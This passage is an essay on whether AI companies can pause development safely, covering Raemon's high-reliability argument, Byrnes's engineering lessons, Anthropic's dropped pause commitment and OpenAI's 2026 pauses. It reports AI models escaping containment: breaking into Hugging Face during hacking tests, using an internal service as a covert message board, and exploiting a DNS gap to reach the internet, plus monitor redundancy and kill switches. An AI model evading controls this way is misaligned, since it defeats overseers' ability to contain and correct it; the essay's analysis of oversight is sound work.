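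These companies often split their engineers into a design team and a verification team, and the verification team is often larger. It has an incentive to find as many important faults per day as its computing budget allows. It also maintains a test plan and a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the product is safe enough. Senior leaders, including the chief executive, review the evidence and decide whether to release the product, wait, or release a reduced version. An autonomous vehicle might start in a few areas, in good weather, at certain times of day. To add rain, the company extends the plan and the safety case, then tests the new conditions, mostly in simulation, and only then lets the cars drive in the rain.

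This is a good answer to Raemon's worry about goodharting. Engineers who find testing a nuisance have a reason to do it badly, so it is better done by people whose success depends on finding faults. The reduced release is also useful, because leaders who would never agree to an indefinite pause may agree to a narrower product.

Hollander admitted to describing a slightly idealized process, and said that the methods for vehicles were still in development. A car company can keep its cars out of the rain, but a company that gives a general-purpose AI to millions of people has much less control over the conditions of use. Some of the dangers Raemon lists could also arise inside an AI company, during training or internal use, before any decision about release.

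### Who can say no

Another commenter described quality engineers in highly regulated manufacturing, whose sole job is to check every proposed change, however small, against the rules, and who can veto it. An AI company could hire such people from other industries. The main weakness of the idea is that they would need workable AI safety rules to enforce, and nobody yet has rules that guarantee a safe model.

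Some industries go further and give every employee stop-work authority, the power to halt any job that seems unsafe. One commenter wondered whether leading AI labs could do something similar, and another replied that this was a dream still several steps away. Such authority would come very close to meeting Raemon's condition that engineers as well as executives be ready to stop. It would also help with slow communication, since a worried engineer would not have to persuade three layers of management first. However, it works best when the person doing the job can see the danger, and Raemon expects the signs in AI to be subtle. The company would also have to decide who may restart the work, or a pause meant to be indefinite could end the next day. Neither commenter offered evidence of how well these arrangements work elsewhere.

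One commenter objected more fundamentally that companies do not develop such cultures on their own. Fines and public embarrassment force them to, and probably nothing else does. The commenter predicted that any company with a strong culture of responsibility would be subject to regulations that enforce it, and cited most high reliability organizations, biomedical research, and banking in the large economies outside the United States as examples.

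The pattern may well be real, but it is weak evidence about causes, because dangerous industries tend to attract both careful managers and regulators. Hollander's chip companies are a partial counterexample. They verify their designs carefully, even though safety is usually not a major concern, because a faulty chip can ruin the company. This suggests that companies are careful when their failures would hurt them. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company, which is a good reason to want regulation.

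Raemon doubted that regulation would be enough. Restrictions meant only to slow AI down could work only if imposed from outside, since they would not build a culture inside a company, and pointless ones would provoke a backlash. Even the best rules Raemon could imagine, as implemented by real bureaucracies, would not be enough to make a company's practices safe. Raemon therefore thought that anyone who means to build AGI eventually needs an organization significantly better than the law requires.

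Biological laboratories provide some support for Raemon's argument. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* reports that regulation has increased over recent decades, but accidents have continued regularly, mostly through avoidable human error and inadequate procedures. Accidents might have been more common without the regulation, but this is hard to know because few countries require laboratories to report them. Canada does require it, so officials there can count the reported accidents.

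### Byrnes on high-reliability engineering

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that people worried about extinction from AI were making a very foolish mistake by rejecting safety practices from other engineering fields. He later called for hundreds of pages specifying how AI should behave and how much error to tolerate. Steven Byrnes responds in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). Byrnes is an AGI safety researcher and physicist who spent about five years at an engineering firm. He did not work on its high-reliability projects himself, but his colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe.

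Their method, as Byrnes describes it, has roughly five parts:

1. Know exactly what the device must do in every situation that matters. A sensor, for instance, must report a certain quantity every few milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise and drift.
2. Know the conditions it will face, including heat, vibration and people trying to break it.
3. Understand it well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its components, allowing for the chance that some will fail.
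4. Run tests that produce many measurements, and compare them with the predictions. A device can pass a test and still give readings that reveal something missing from the engineers' models.
5. Build it with meticulous checks, using people who care about getting it right when nobody is watching, in an organization that investigates near misses.

Raemon's post is mostly about the fifth part, but AGI makes even the first part difficult. Byrnes imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist. An AGI would be valuable because it could come up with such ideas. Nobody understands AGI in the way the third part requires, either.

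Byrnes still thinks the method is relevant. The solar probe's instrument had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, and it did, although no one could rehearse the flight. AGI will also have to behave well the first time it has a real opportunity to seize power, and Byrnes knows of no other way to get a new system right on the first attempt. He thinks a specification would have to describe the AI's motives or disposition instead of its individual actions, but says he doesn't know how to write one.

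Byrnes disagrees that a specification need only list what the AI must not do, as the law already does in large part. He argues that a capable AI that obeys only the letter of a list will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, a single instruction not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages. Either way, nobody knows how to make it obey reliably.

Another reply, which matters more for bootstrapping, is that people can learn by trial and error if AI improves gradually. Byrnes compares this to checking whether a nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere by first testing one with a tenth of the yield, then two tenths. Safe tests at lower yields don't rule out a disaster at full yield. The comparison is a little unfair, because weaker AI systems do misbehave in small ways that people can study, while a small bomb would give no partial ignition to learn from. But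 the gradual plan still needs someone who understands the system well enough to say why good behavior at one level of capability should continue at the next, when the AI has options it never had before.

Commenters suggested several ways to use part of the method now. One proposed aiming for 99.99 percent reliability on narrow tasks, just as vehicle engineers make a car safe without solving every problem that traffic causes. Byrnes thought this was like testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. Language models can be very reliable in familiar situations, but nobody had yet built one that users could not trick into breaking its rules.

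Another commenter pointed out that there will be many AIs, so engineers can use redundancy. If two monitors each miss one bad action in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, only one in a million will get past both. The gain shrinks if both monitors are built from the same model and share its faults.

A third suggestion, drawn from Nancy Leveson's work, was that engineers specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the states in which those outcomes become possible. To protect a device from lightning, for example, they make sure it is never outside in a thunderstorm. This requires much less foresight than listing everything an AGI should do, though someone still has to recognize the dangerous states.

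A commenter with experience of large cloud systems warned that each improvement in reliability beyond about 99.9 percent requires giving up far more money, features and speed than the last. The commenter expected competitors to overtake any company that accepted those losses.

Troynikov proposed engineering the things around the AI that people do understand, such as the computing power and electricity it uses. A switch that has no network connection and cuts power to a data center is far simpler than the AI inside, and a company can test it thoroughly in advance. The switch would not stop a model that had already copied itself elsewhere, which is the first danger on Raemon's list. Someone at the company would also still have to decide to use it.

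## What AI companies have done when stopping was at issue

After publishing the post, Raemon spent a couple of months trying to find out why safety-minded staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not put more emphasis on high reliability. In a self-review in January 2024, Raemon wrote that the effort had "petered out" and might not have done much good. Raemon did not explain the staff's priorities in the review, so the inquiry is weak evidence for or against the argument. It does suggest that an AI company's culture is hard to learn about from outside.

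By then Anthropic had announced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk with safety levels modeled on those of biological laboratories. Raemon thought it was plausibly a step in the right direction, but could not decide whether it would meaningfully constrain the company or was an elaborate form of "safetywashing", which means appearing safe without being so.

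The answer matters more now because the bootstrapping plan is under way. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models. It covers AI research in general, so it does not show how much of the work went into alignment. Even if the true figure is half that, AI went from leading almost none of the work to leading a substantial part of it within six months. If a company has to determine whether the next system is safe before each increase in capability, it will have to do so more often and in less time.

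### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of the RSP, from September 2023, came close to what Raemon had asked for. It committed Anthropic to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to apply the required safeguards. Its if-then rules required, for example, stricter safeguards if a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic wrote detailed standards for ASL-2 and ASL-3, the levels it expected to reach soon, and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

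Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. In the post announcing it, Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had achieved some of its aims. The policy had pushed the company to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and had made the importance of safeguards clear to a growing workforce. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted broadly similar policies within months. But Anthropic said it had run into three problems as well.

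The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models come out before such long studies finish. Governments had also moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. A single company might also be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND considered security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

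Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's intent. Instead it separated the measures it would take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades itself on them. Every three to six months it also publishes a report on the risks of its models, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

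After readers asked for clarifications, version 3.1 stated more clearly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, the latest as of July 2026, took effect on 26 May and mainly revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log.

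The argument against the new policy is that freedom to pause adds nothing, because every company already has it. A commitment is useful when the company would rather not keep it, and Anthropic removed its commitment to pause before reaching the levels where keeping it would have been hardest. The ambiguity could also have led to the opposite conclusion, because under Raemon's standard for a pause, an inconclusive trial is a reason to wait.

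Critics can also point to a pattern of smaller changes. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would prevent rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Both changes may have been sensible, and Anthropic published them, but both made the rules easier to satisfy.

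In Anthropic's defense, a promise that nobody can keep is a poor safeguard, because the company will eventually break it or satisfy its wording but not its purpose. Admitting the problem early is better. Anthropic also says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. That works as long as the safeguards exist, but at the higher levels they may not, and the cautious choice would then be to stop.

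Of the three reasons, the ambiguity of the thresholds best fits Raemon's list of obstacles, because it shows how hard it is to notice that the time to pause has come. Two weeks before it released version 3.0, Anthropic had concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would have liked. Competition and government inaction are largely outside the list, because Raemon's obstacles are mostly internal. Anthropic could overcome all of them and still have a strong motive not to pause alone.

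### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped parts of its work several times in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) described one small case. Employees trying out a model that could work on a task for a long time saw it fail in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused their access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access.

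In a more serious case that began the same month, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then stopped using its most advanced models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, and reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could resume.

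On 7 August OpenAI found another reason to slow down when, after internal tests, it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). "Critical" is the top category in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to the RSP. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

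On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that the model would behave, and gave no date for starting it.

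The broadest halt came in September. An AI agent in training was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot through it. OpenAI's safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, according to the company's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped that run and later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of those models with tools.

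OpenAI later dated this pause from 20 September to 1 October. The wider halt may have begun days after 20 September, since the company announced it only on 25 September. On 23 October, OpenAI said it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Who noticed and who could stop the work

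In July, OpenAI was slow to recognize the danger. Its models had been using an internal software service as a message board and as a route to the internet. The service became unstable and went down on 4 July, and staff began handling this as a security incident the next day, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But OpenAI did not halt the hacking tests until it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, and it connected that activity to the attack on Hugging Face a day later, as *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* recounts. The company had a visible symptom for two weeks before it stopped the tests, which is a fairly clear example of the missed warning signs that Raemon had expected.

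OpenAI detected the problem much faster in September, but it did not stop the run any faster. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

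A month earlier, OpenAI had described a rule for such cases. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. If this rule covered the September alert, the staff missed the deadline by about two hours. The rule is still a good one, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue and lets the people closest to the problem act without waiting for an executive, much like stop-work authority in other industries.

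The rule covers individual runs, but Raemon's condition is about whether to build the next generation at all, a decision that more senior people make. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The advisers have no veto, so much depends on what the leaders want.

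A rule written in advance seems to have helped stop real projects in August, which complicates Raemon's view that the problem is one of culture rather than process. The framework required extra safeguards during development for any model at the critical level, and when OpenAI could not rule that level out, it paused the work that did not meet the requirement. But the break-in at Hugging Face had just embarrassed the company, so the timing may have mattered more than the rule.

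OpenAI has since made stopping easier. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that connects all research use of its models and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function into a program. It also stops the models if Control Room itself fails. This should fix the fault that let the September run continue, but it doesn't address the two weeks in July when nobody had yet decided to intervene.

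The company is also trying to make it harder to get permission to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behavior that is harder to predict than an aircraft's. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI said in that document that it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so at that stage it depends mainly on containment and monitoring.

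### What the staff did, and how long a pause could last

OpenAI's employees had plenty to do during its pauses, although Raemon had worried about what to do with idle staff. In August they hardened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and moved paused projects onto more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. Smaller training runs, other research, and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI held its DevDay conference in San Francisco on 29 September, in the middle of the broader halt.

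This is roughly how a company would want to run a short pause, because everyone affected either had a repair to work on or could return to an ordinary job. An indefinite pause would be harder, because if nobody knows how to make the next model safe, there is no list of repairs. Some of the work that continued could also have made AI more capable, which is the risk Raemon saw in telling people to find something useful to do.

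The terms on which OpenAI resumed are more encouraging. It said in September that it would restart training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The length of the pause therefore depended on whether the safeguards were adequate rather than on a date, as Raemon wants. But by Raemon's standards, that was easy to determine. Engineers could find the DNS gap, close it in two independent layers and test the result. They have no comparable test for whether a much more capable model will stay loyal once it has a real chance to seize power.

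A short pause is therefore only modest evidence that a company could manage an indefinite one. Suppose that a company able to stop indefinitely would have paused in September with probability 0.95, and that one unable to would still have paused with probability 0.6, since the repair was quick and the public was watching. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the chance that OpenAI could stop indefinitely at about 61 percent (0.95 / 1.55). These numbers are made up, but any plausible ones would give a similarly small shift, because the pause was easy enough for either kind of company.

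OpenAI abandoned the model involved in the September incident and planned a new training run with better alignment, according to TechSpot. It also canceled the release of a new model around the same time, as reported in Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). It described the August security work as causing "great cost and delays" to its research, with monitoring alone adding roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. These decisions show that OpenAI will accept setbacks for the sake of safety, but in each case it could expect to carry on with another model or a safer setup. An indefinite pause might leave it with neither, and would give researchers who disagreed far more time to leave for a rival than two weeks did.

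### Rivals who keep going

Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause in August. It argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check this, and there are reasons to doubt it. Anthropic had found that its own models broke into real systems during evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Such tests often run with some safeguards off, so the results do not directly contradict Anthropic's claim about its full safeguards.

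A less careful competitor can also influence a company's safety rules. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. OpenAI said it would make such changes cautiously.

The companies have begun to look for a joint solution, much as Jurkovic proposed. The leading developers signed a letter on "pacing" the frontier, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for collective action by the labs, along with government measures to change their incentives and help with monitoring. But the call for a slowdown helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, and President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Raemon's advice is of little help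 here, because a company's internal culture cannot make a competitor stop.

### Whether employees can speak up

Raemon wanted engineers who see a warning sign to be able to reach someone who can act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set up formal channels for raising concerns. In early 2026, Anthropic expanded its procedure for reporting RSP violations, and employees can now ask informally whether something might be a violation. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and the Safety Advisory Group resolves disagreements. But these channels are only useful if employees believe they can use them safely, and a dispute in October raised doubts about this at OpenAI.

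OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

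Outsiders do not have the evidence to decide who is right. A company that handles dangerous technology needs rules about confidential information, and some of those rules protect safety. But if other employees believe the three lost their jobs for being too open with an evaluator, some will keep quiet next time, even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

Later in October METR, an outside evaluator, also publicly reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had been using in July to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI responded that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This was a healthy exchange, and it shows why it matters that employees feel free to talk to evaluators.

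Company statements and news reports are poor evidence about a company's culture. Companies decide what to publish, usually after lawyers and press officers have reviewed it. OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting that an automatic shutdown had failed, but outsiders don't know what else it might have admitted. Journalists depend on the few people willing to talk. In August, Axios cited one unnamed source who saw a broad shift in how the labs thought about safety. It also quoted Dan Shipper, who runs a different company, Every, on the "real concern" among researchers. Both may be right, but neither can say how common the concern is or whether it changes people's everyday work.

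The bigger gap is that companies announce pauses but not the times when an engineer notices something odd and lets it go, or when a manager puts off a difficult conversation until the run has finished. Raemon was most worried about these failures. An AI company could publish staff surveys and near-miss counts like those hospitals use, along with the number of times employees asked to stop a run and what happened next.
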